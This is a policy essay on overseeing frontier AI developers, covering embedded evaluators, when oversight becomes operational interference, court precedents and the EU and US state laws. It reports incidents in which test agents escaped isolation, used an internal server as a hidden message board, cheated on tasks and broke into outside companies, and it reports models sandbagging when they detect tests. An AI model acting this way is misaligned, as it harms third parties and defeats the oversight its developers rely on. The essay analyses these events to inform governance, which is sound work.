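# Oversight of frontier AI developers and the line between supervision and operational interference

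## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and why the limits are disputed

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Oversight of these companies means any checking by an outsider who has some standing to do it under a law or a contract.

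Until 2026, most outside checks were tests of models close to release. That year, two leading developers promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of their own staff. People disagree about how much power such outsiders should have. They can watch, test and advise, and some proposals would also let them give orders. Somewhere along that range, they begin to run part of the company. Oversight becomes operational interference when it takes over or disrupts the decisions and systems a developer uses for its daily work. Such interference may still be justified, but the reasons for it must differ from those for letting outsiders observe.

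### From training run to release

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips. The model first learns to predict large amounts of text. This adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In a later phase called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Many current models work as agents that run code and operate other software for long stretches with little human direction.

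The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. It compares the results with its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Staff may run these tests with weaker safeguards than customers would encounter, to learn what the model can do without them.

Companies often use AI systems internally well before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) defined internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expected companies to use their most capable systems internally first, to write code and automate parts of AI research, and thought that some might never be released. They noted that Google had already used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. They also acknowledged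 that people outside the companies knew little about such use.

A model can still change after its release to the public or to selected customers. The developer may connect it to new tools or let customers train it further for their own purposes.

An outsider could step in at any of these points. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an approach in which testers examine a model when its benchmark scores pass those of the best earlier model, even during training. They would test it again after significant changes to the released system, or when research elsewhere gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. An outsider could also start earlier, by reading the plan for a training run or inspecting the tasks on which the model will train. In practice, outsiders have mostly come late. Some had no access before release, some had less than a week, and a few had more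 than twenty working days.

### Regulators, supervisors, auditors and evaluators

The debate involves four kinds of overseer, and people often use the terms for them loosely. They differ in who appoints them, who pays them and what they can compel.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | What the overseer can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A legislature, by statute | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Compliance with general rules, under penalty; in some industries, a licence before sale |
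| Supervisor | A public agency, from its own staff | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Information on a continuing basis, and corrective steps chosen case by case |
| Auditor | Usually the developer, sometimes because a law demands an audit | Usually the developer | Little directly; the auditor can refuse to confirm the developer's claims |
| Evaluator | The developer by invitation, or a government institute | The developer, donors or a government | Normally nothing beyond what the contract grants |

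Regulators and supervisors often sit in the same agency. A regulator writes rules for every firm, while a supervisor, of which bank examiners are the usual example, follows one firm over time and has discretion over how to respond to problems. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory third-party testing of AI models and a government agency that could block or withdraw those posing unacceptable risk. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

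Elliot Jones explained in an interview with Lawfare that in an audit, everyone knows from the start what the auditor will check and against what standard, and the check may extend to how a company's staff work. An evaluation can be more exploratory and usually concerns the model. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They concede that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are still young, so much of what is called auditing in AI is closer to evaluation. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for a public-interest body to audit the auditors.

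A statute can change an outsider's role without making it a supervisor. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire a private firm every year to conduct an independent audit.

### Why tests of finished models came to look insufficient

Outside evaluators usually test a model through an API, an interface that lets them send it tasks and receive its answers. This is comparatively cheap and reveals little about how the developer built the model. It also has two weaknesses that became harder to ignore during 2025 and 2026.

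One reason the limits are disputed is that models may behave differently under test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that some then perform below their ability or behave more cooperatively. A good result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test, and more testing of the same kind cannot show which. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, concludes that external evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, since it would do some of the work, but this does not remove the ambiguity in the test results.

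The other weakness is that an API gives access only to the model. An evaluator who sends prompts cannot learn what permissions the company gives its own agents, whether its monitoring software flags harmful actions, or whether anyone reads the flags. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation.

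The example that most people in the field now cite happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have had no internet connection reached the internet through an internal server for software packages. They also used that server as a message board, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes this largely to agents trying to cheat on their test tasks by finding the solutions elsewhere. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

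The trouble began in training, when an agent left the first note on the server on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. When the server broke down in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know what that activity meant. They had the server repaired, testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

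A requirement to test models before release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The faults lay in how the company trained the model, isolated its test environments and shared information between teams.

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company found the cases in its own records after a review of more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a further case in September. In the July incidents, the models had reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third party's evaluation environment. Outside testing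 is therefore not purely a remedy, because the testers also operate systems that have to contain the dangerous abilities they test.

### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier AI developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. He named METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, as a candidate. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, in both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

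Amodei wanted companies to slow the pace of development and the evaluators to verify that they did. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to play a large part in building the next generation of AI, and he feared this process could move faster than anyone could control. He also thought every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as writing that evaluators inside a company could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it does what it claims. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic's published reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

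Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He said details would follow. His reply was much less detailed than Amodei's text and did not specify who the evaluators would be or what they could publish.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this arrangement embedded assessment. Independent evaluators receive access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The comparison fits where the evaluators work but is weaker on their powers, because a bank supervisor is a public official whom the bank did not choose and cannot remove, whereas an embedded evaluator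 is there by invitation. Amodei's list of duties includes verifying, reporting and helping to assess, but not stop authority, the power to halt training, internal use or release.

Some of this has since happened. By mid-October, METR had six employees at Anthropic with company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law.

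### The two fears

Many critics of these arrangements worry that outsiders will see too little to matter. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. After the July incident, OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work on its premises for six days, as described in their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excluded the incident's beginnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR says a full inquiry into such an incident would take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging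 Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Leicht's *Send Them In* proposes government backing as the remedy, since nothing obliges a company to grant even six days of access.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation makes sense only where a law forbids the release of dangerous systems. Its author knows of no model that an external evaluation blocked, postponed or constrained before release. That claim rests on one writer's knowledge and counts only changes forced on a company. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's first assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring of its agents. Such findings can improve safety even if the evaluator cannot enforce changes, provided the developer wants to know about them, but the paper's criticism applies when the developer does not.

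The opposite fear is that overseers will end up making decisions they neither understand nor answer for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. An industry body would be expected to take that view. Apollo Research's position is stronger evidence of the knowledge gap, because it argues for outside review of training runs yet grants that developers have "substantially more context and expertise" on their own runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. Apollo replies that the gap is uneven. It argues that detecting whether a model covertly pursues its own goals takes skills that building models does not, and that an evaluator can develop those skills in one place and apply them at several companies.

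This fear concerns accountability as well as expertise. A developer bears the consequences of delaying a model, and faces customers, courts and shareholders if it releases a dangerous one. An evaluator whose advice turns out wrong in either direction is much less exposed. Regulators answer to legislatures and courts, but they may lack the technical staff, which Brundage and colleagues give as a reason for not relying on governments alone. Even oversight without decision-making power takes up engineers' time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow or displace other work. Amodei wants more oversight than most executives do, but he also advises governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", a phrase that an essay in Lawfare adopts as a principle for legislation.

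Measures that relieve one fear tend to worsen the other, as the July incident shows. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on the repaired server, it made an operational decision, meaning one about how a particular piece of work is done. An outsider who had seen the messages from May might have warned against restarting. One with the authority to stop the tests could have prevented the restart, but would then have had to judge whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI's own staff got that question wrong, even with access to every log and engineer.

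## What makes oversight operational interference

Most of what overseers ask for falls somewhere between ordering a training run to stop, which plainly intervenes in a company's work, and reading last month's logs, which plainly does not. Whether overseers call it advice, a finding or a request is a poor guide to how much it changes what the company does.

The scale below ranks an overseer's acts roughly by how much of a decision they shift from the developer to the overseer. It is a working tool for comparing cases and does not come from any statute or published standard.

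| Act | What the overseer does | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads records, attends meetings, interviews staff | Everything |
| Test | Runs its own trials on a model or a safeguard | Everything, though the trial may disturb the thing under test |
| Report | Tells management, a government or the public what it found | Everything, with more people watching |
| Recommend | Says what it thinks the developer should do | Whether to follow the advice |
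| Require a result | Sets an outcome that the developer must reach, often by a date | How to reach it |
| Prescribe a method | Chooses the tool, procedure or design | How to carry out the chosen method |
| Stop the work | Halts training, internal use or release | What to do instead |
| Run the work | Gives the daily instructions, or installs people who do | Little or nothing |

The biggest change comes when an overseer moves from recommending to requiring, because until then the developer is free to disagree. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a proposal on accountability at AI companies, treats control as including the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome. It does not count warning, auditing, publishing or recommending as control.

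This order is only rough. A two-day halt leaves every technical choice with the company, whereas a compulsory monitoring tool may shape its engineers' work for years. One kind of act can also amount to another. If only one known technique can achieve a required result, the overseer has in practice prescribed that technique, and if nothing can achieve it, the overseer has in effect ordered a halt.

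### Four questions that place an act

Since wording is unreliable, it helps to ask four questions about any act of oversight. The first is who chose among the available options, since the person who signed the decision may not have made it. If engineers propose three repairs and management picks one after hearing the overseer's opinion, management decided. If the overseer had already ruled out two of the three, the overseer made most of the decision.

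Whether a recommendation is effectively a requirement can depend on what the overseer can do if the developer refuses. An evaluator whose recommendation is ignored can leave or, if the contract allows, report that the company ignored it. If a supervisor with the power to close the company made the same recommendation, few managers would treat it as optional.

It also matters who is accountable for the outcome. Whoever made the decision should have to explain the outcome to a court, a legislature or shareholders, and bear any loss. If the overseer made the decision but only the developer is accountable, the arrangement is flawed even if the decision was good.

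The remaining question is whether the act touches a live system, meaning one that current work depends on. An overseer can bring down a monitoring server with a careless query without making any decisions. Testing is near the top of the table, among the mild acts, but a test on a live system may do more damage than an order to repair a fault.

Oversight becomes operational interference when the overseer decides how a particular piece of work is done, leaves the developer no real choice about it, or disrupts a system in use. Who is accountable helps to show whether the interference is tolerable, but is not part of the definition.

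### Cost, delay, general rules and vetoes

Several things that companies dislike about oversight, and may describe as interference, fall outside the definition. An engineer who spends two days explaining a monitor to an evaluator loses two days' work, but the company still decides how the monitor operates. Such demands on staff time become interference only when they take people away from a running system that needs them, for example by occupying the only engineer on call during an outage.

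Waiting three weeks for test results delays a release without changing who decides on it. But if the developer may not proceed until the overseer replies, and the overseer has no deadline, the developer effectively needs the overseer's consent.

A general rule limits every developer's options before they face a particular choice. A law might require all developers to keep records of their agents' actions for a year, but each company would still design its own record-keeping. An instruction to change the logging on one server tonight, by contrast, concerns a single piece of work. General rules can be very detailed, so they can still be intrusive. But a company can plan for a general rule or challenge it in advance, and its competitors have to follow it too.

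A veto lets its holder block a decision at a set point, such as before release, but not choose what happens instead. A company might face a veto over releases a few times a year, so its daily work is left alone. A veto over every training run or every change to a monitor would interfere with that work, because engineers would need permission for ordinary tasks.

Interference may still be right. During the Second World War, the US government temporarily seized several oil refineries after labour disputes threatened production. The government was then running the work itself, and defenders of the seizures could point to the need for fuel. The case for interference is strongest when the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, the company cannot or will not act in time, and no milder measure would work. It also helps if the interference ends on a fixed date and the overseer must account for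 it afterwards.

An order halting OpenAI's cybersecurity tests before the Hugging Face break-in would fit that description in hindsight. But an overseer has to justify an order by what it knew when it acted, which makes such cases harder to judge at the time.

### Six demands on one monitor

Suppose a developer runs several thousand AI agents that write code and start experiments. A monitoring system reads their actions, and a classifier scores each action for signs of sabotage or unauthorised access. A small team reviews the actions with high scores, and the highest scores automatically suspend the agent. An overseer learns that the monitor missed an agent that copied passwords, and makes six demands that it has the legal power to enforce.

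| Demand | Place on the scale | Who makes the operational decision | Effect on live systems | Interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the monitor's logs | Observe | Developer | None, if staff export them from storage | No |
| An interview with an engineer | Observe | Developer | None, unless the engineer is handling an incident | No |
| A live test of the monitor | Test | Developer | Direct | Possibly |
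| A fix within 30 days | Require a result | Developer, within the overseer's target | Only through the developer's own repairs | Usually not |
| A named classifier | Prescribe a method | Overseer | Through the change it orders | Yes |
| A halt to a training run | Stop the work | Overseer | Direct | Yes |

The logs may contain confidential code, so the overseer is responsible for any leak of its copies, but a leak would be a security problem and would not change how the monitor works. Interviewing the engineer does not affect the monitor either, as long as the overseer only asks questions. If the overseer remarks that a threshold looks too high and the engineer lowers it that afternoon, an outsider has changed the monitor, probably without any record of it.

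In the live test, the overseer plants staged misbehaviour among the agents' real actions. Testing a copy of the monitor would be safer, but it could not show whether the reviewers read the flags. But staged alarms compete with real ones for the reviewers' attention, and an automatic suspension might stop legitimate work. The overseer could agree the time with a few managers and let one of them abort the test, which makes it less of a surprise but leaves the developer in charge of its own system. In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which models under test reached real organisations' systems from a third party's evaluation environment. Those incidents are a reason to accept some loss of surprise in return for the developer keeping control.

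An overseer might give a developer 30 days to fix its monitor so that it catches at least 95 of 100 staged cases. The developer could retrain the classifier or add a second monitor. The overseer is responsible for setting a sensible target, and the developer is responsible for meeting it. But if the developer can meet the deadline only by buying one particular product, the overseer has also chosen the method by setting that deadline.

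When the overseer names the classifier, it openly takes that choice away from the developer. A classifier that the overseer has seen work well at another company may still miss kinds of sabotage specific to this one, or produce more false alarms than the reviewers can handle. When something next goes wrong, the developer can say it installed what the overseer ordered, and the overseer can blame the way the developer configured it. An overseer might reasonably accept that risk after the developer's own repairs had failed twice, but it would then share responsibility for the result.

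Halting the training run delays the company's work and leaves expensive chips idle, though the company can save a checkpoint and resume later. Whether the halt is justified depends largely on how the run relates to the fault. If the run relies on the agents that the monitor failed to watch, every further hour repeats the exposure. If the run is unrelated to those agents and is merely the company's most valuable project, halting it is a penalty or a means of pressure, and the overseer would need the power to punish.

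If the same six demands come from an embedded evaluator whose contract grants only access, the fix, the classifier and the halt are recommendations, however firmly worded. A developer that follows them has made the decision itself and is responsible for it.

### Regulators inside a savings bank

American courts have had to classify acts like these for their own purposes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) concerned federal regulators who had become deeply involved in Independent American Savings Association, a Texas savings bank. They first persuaded Thomas Gaubert, its chairman and largest shareholder, to withdraw from its management. In 1986, they threatened to close the bank unless its directors and managers left. The regional regulator recommended the replacements, including a chief executive who had worked for the regulator.

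The regulator's officials then took part in the bank's daily business. They recommended a consultant, advised on whether, when and how to put subsidiaries into bankruptcy, mediated salary disputes and reviewed a draft lawsuit. They never took formal action against the bank, which followed their advice every time. Almost all of this was worded as recommendation, but the trial court thought the government would probably have taken over the bank sooner if the bank and Gaubert had not cooperated. Because refusal risked a takeover and the regulators had also chosen managers for the bank, they came close to running it themselves.

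The new directors soon announced that the bank's debts far exceeded its assets, and the government took it over. Gaubert sued the United States for $100 million, alleging that officials had been negligent in selecting the new management and in taking part in daily decisions. US law lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, except when those employees perform "discretionary" functions. An appeals court read the exception as covering policy decisions but not operational ones. In its view, the regulators' actions became operational when they began to advise the managers and join in their decisions.

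The Supreme Court rejected that split. It reasoned that running a bank from day to day requires judgement, and that an official can exercise judgement for reasons of public policy at any level. The exception therefore applies where an official had the kind of choice that policy considerations could inform. It does not protect an official who crashes a car on the way to a meeting, because decisions about steering have no basis in banking policy. The regulators' conduct remained supervisory despite their constant presence and the force of their recommendations.

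Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the decision-maker's rank often matters. In his example, a dock foreman who stacks fertiliser dangerously to save money is not protected, even if he weighed cost against safety, because that was not his job. A cabinet secretary who made the same choice would be protected.

The ruling in United States v. Gaubert settles less about interference than its language suggests. The Court was deciding whether Gaubert could sue the government. At that stage it had to accept his factual allegations as true, including that regulators had substituted their decisions for the directors', and it still ruled against him. The same conduct can therefore be "supervisory" for the purpose of liability and still be operational interference as defined here. The discretionary function exception also covers only claims against the United States, so it doesn't protect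 an evaluator working under a private contract. The ruling is still a reason not to classify acts by how routine they are, because a bank examiner's everyday advice can carry out public policy, and an occasional high-level order can control a small technical detail.

### Parent companies and polluted plants

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) is closer to the problem because the Supreme Court had to decide when supervising a business becomes operating it. The case concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that would cost tens of millions of dollars to clean up. A 1980 federal law makes anyone who operated a polluting plant liable for such costs, but it defines an operator only as a person who operates one. From 1965 to 1972, the plant belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, a food company. CPC selected the subsidiary's directors and placed its own executives in senior posts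 there. The trial judge held that this influence made CPC an operator.

The Supreme Court held that the judge should have asked whether CPC ran the plant itself, not whether it controlled the subsidiary. An operator in this sense directs work connected with pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. A parent company may monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. It becomes one when its agent's actions at the plant are, "in degree and detail", "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight".

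Executives who held posts in both companies raised little difficulty, since courts presume that such people act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The Court focused on G.R.D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director, who had no post at the subsidiary and could only have been acting for the parent. It thought that Williams's role might have gone too far and sent the case back for further examination of what he did. An embedded evaluator is in a similar position, working inside the developer without holding a post there.

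According to Cannon and Michaels's *US v Bestfoods Postscript* (2003), the claim against CPC then rested on Williams's requests that the subsidiary keep him informed about pollution control and copy him on correspondence, and on his advice to delay. In *Bestfoods v. Aerojet-General Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2001), the trial judge reversed his earlier conclusion and found CPC not liable.

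His findings describe an overseer whose instructions often had little effect. In October 1966, Williams urged the subsidiary to hold back a waste disposal plan. A vice president replied that the plan should move as fast as good engineering allowed. It went to the state regulator within weeks, and the board approved $375,000 for it. In 1968, Williams wrote that staff should stall unannounced inspectors and send him their draft answers to official questionnaires. Five months later, an employee reported that the subsidiary had been filing information about its pollution controls without consulting Williams. Much of what Williams wrote as orders about particular work was in effect advice, judged by who made the decisions and what happened when the subsidiary refused.

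In *MRP Properties Company, LLC v. United States* (2023), the Sixth Circuit applied the same definition of an operator to the federal government. During the Second World War, federal officials told refineries what to make and for whom, rationed their crude oil and steel, and inspected their plants. To fill the orders, some refineries changed their processes in ways that produced more waste, and the steel shortage delayed leak repairs. The later owner of twelve refinery sites argued that all this had made the government an operator, so it should share the cost of cleaning up.

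The appeals court disagreed. The refineries' own employees had handled the waste, and the companies had decided how to process the oil and where to dump what remained. The court contrasted this with an Idaho case in which the government had operated a mine's waste dumps, because the US Forest Service had told the mine how to design them and where to put them.

This contrast is similar, but not identical, to the difference between requiring a result and prescribing a method. The Sixth Circuit also noted that utility regulators often tell electricity companies how to provide their service without becoming operators of power stations. The court was concerned with control over waste disposal, the one activity that the statute addresses. Interference may likewise be limited to one activity. An overseer that specifies which classifier a developer must use has taken over part of the developer's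 monitoring, but no other part of the company.

The pollution rule still does not apply directly to AI. It determines who pays for past damage, and an overseer can badly disrupt a developer's systems without operating anything. A parent company also owns its subsidiary, so it is entitled to direct it in many ways that an outside evaluator is not. Most importantly, the Supreme Court could judge Williams's conduct by settled norms for parent companies. Embedded evaluators began work at AI developers only in 2026, so nobody can yet say what conduct would be eccentric for them.

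### Whether any line exists

A sceptic could take the same cases as proof that trying to separate supervision from operational interference is futile. Wartime refineries changed their processes because of orders that did not mention processes, and regulators replaced a bank's management without issuing a formal order. On this view, any overseer with real power steers operations, and the distinction mainly helps companies resist oversight.

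The history of banking gives this objection some weight. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that American finance is privately owned but managed by public and private interests together, with no stark line between them, and that each generation settles the boundary again. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeals court's distinction between discretionary and operational acts as "nonexistent". The boundary would be similarly unclear at an AI developer, where engineers who know that an evaluator will test for deception are likely to train the model with that test in mind, long before anyone makes a demand.

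Influence comes in degrees, which is why the scale has eight steps and no single border, but people can divide responsibility even where they share influence. In Conti-Brown and Vanatta's account of banking, banks keep the frontline management of risk, and the government carries the residual risk because it has in effect guaranteed that the system will survive. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name a person for every consequential decision and to write a record before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Such a record would make the dispute over the classifier manageable, because the overseer would have to explain why it chose that tool and the developer would have to explain how it installed it.

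This reply is weak because the person named on a record may not be the one who really made the decision. The savings bank's new directors were formally in charge, so a record that listed only them would have been accurate but misleading. It would also need to include the advice they received and what they expected to happen if they declined it. Even then, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, a record makes someone explain a decision but does not ensure that the explanation has any consequences. A complete record of who ran the bank would not have helped Gaubert, because the law protected the regulators' choices whether or not they were negligent.

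Assigning responsibility is even harder when an overseer does nothing. If it sees a fault in a training run that it could halt and lets the run continue, it has also made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability for failing to act in their definition of control. An overseer that expects blame for whatever it allows has good reason to inspect more closely and ask to approve smaller and smaller decisions. Its power to halt a run can therefore gradually lead it to manage the developer's work.

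## The powers that laws and agreements now give overseers

Of the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, only the EU's AI Act expressly lets a public authority take a model off the market. The state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report incidents. Much of the other oversight in 2026 depended on developers' consent, or on general laws against deception and public hazards that long predate frontier AI.

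### Requests that carry fines in the EU

The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, called models with systemic risk. These providers must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that current frontier models far exceed.

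The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to ai-act-law.eu.

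Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This access covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which is narrower than access to the company. A 2026 implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, supplements the Act's articles on evaluations and fines.

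The strongest powers are in the EU AI Act's *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are in effect requirements, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers and to refusing access for an evaluation.

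The Act sets uneven conditions for these measures. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such precondition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", though general EU law would also require it to be proportionate. Although a fine does not itself fix a faulty safeguard, the Commission can impose one for a breach of Article 55 without evaluating the model.

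Article 93 also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider then offers to reduce the risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Letting the provider choose the method seems to avoid operational interference, but once it has promised to use a particular classifier in its monitor, its engineers may no longer be free to replace that classifier when a better one appears. A commitment to a result, such as a detection rate, would give them more freedom to change methods.

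The powers in Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the market. The article does not mention training or internal use, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. After the Hugging Face break-in, which came mainly from an unreleased research model, the Commission would have had nothing to recall and could have struggled to show that the Act applied. It could still ask about the safeguards involved if OpenAI also relied on them for a model it sold in Europe.

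The power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and the Commission made its first information requests that month. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act in July but left Article 93 unchanged.

### The Code of Practice and the developer's choice of evaluator

A provider can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

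Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Each signatory chooses its own evaluator, and may do without one if the model is similar to another it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could apply quite often, particularly to a company that starts looking late and disputes what "early" means.

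These evaluators test the model. They do not audit whether the company obeys its own rules, and the code gives them no authority to demand changes. The code lists kinds of risk that every signatory must examine, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, but each signatory decides in its safety framework how much of each risk is acceptable. An evaluator may therefore report a dangerous ability that the developer considers tolerable under its own thresholds. The Commission, as supervisor, could then use the evaluator's findings to challenge those thresholds.

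### American state laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

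SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries can inform the state about systems the public may never see, but the developers write them. SB 53 gives the Office no power to test the model, inspect the monitor or order a repair.

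Incident reporting is also limited. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law covers only "critical safety incidents", a narrow category. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident caused real damage when they broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test, but their actions did not clearly fit any of these descriptions.

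New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53 in design but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office may in time acquire a supervisor's expertise, but the act does not give it anything like a bank examiner's power to order corrections.

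Illinois went further with SB 315, whose annual audits begin in 2028. In the wording that Charnock and colleagues quote, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The legislature wrote the section, so the standard is formally an outside one. But the section requires the developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Much of what the auditor checks will therefore be text that the developer wrote.

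The quality of such an audit depends on how precise the developer's promises are. Charnock and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". An auditor could hardly find a breach of either commitment. It would be easier to show that a developer had broken a promise to review every high-severity alert within an hour, so auditing companies against their own rules may reward those that promise less.

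Checking a company against its own rules is still useful. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is true, an auditor might have found the problem just by comparing those policies with the company's practice, without deciding what a good policy would be.

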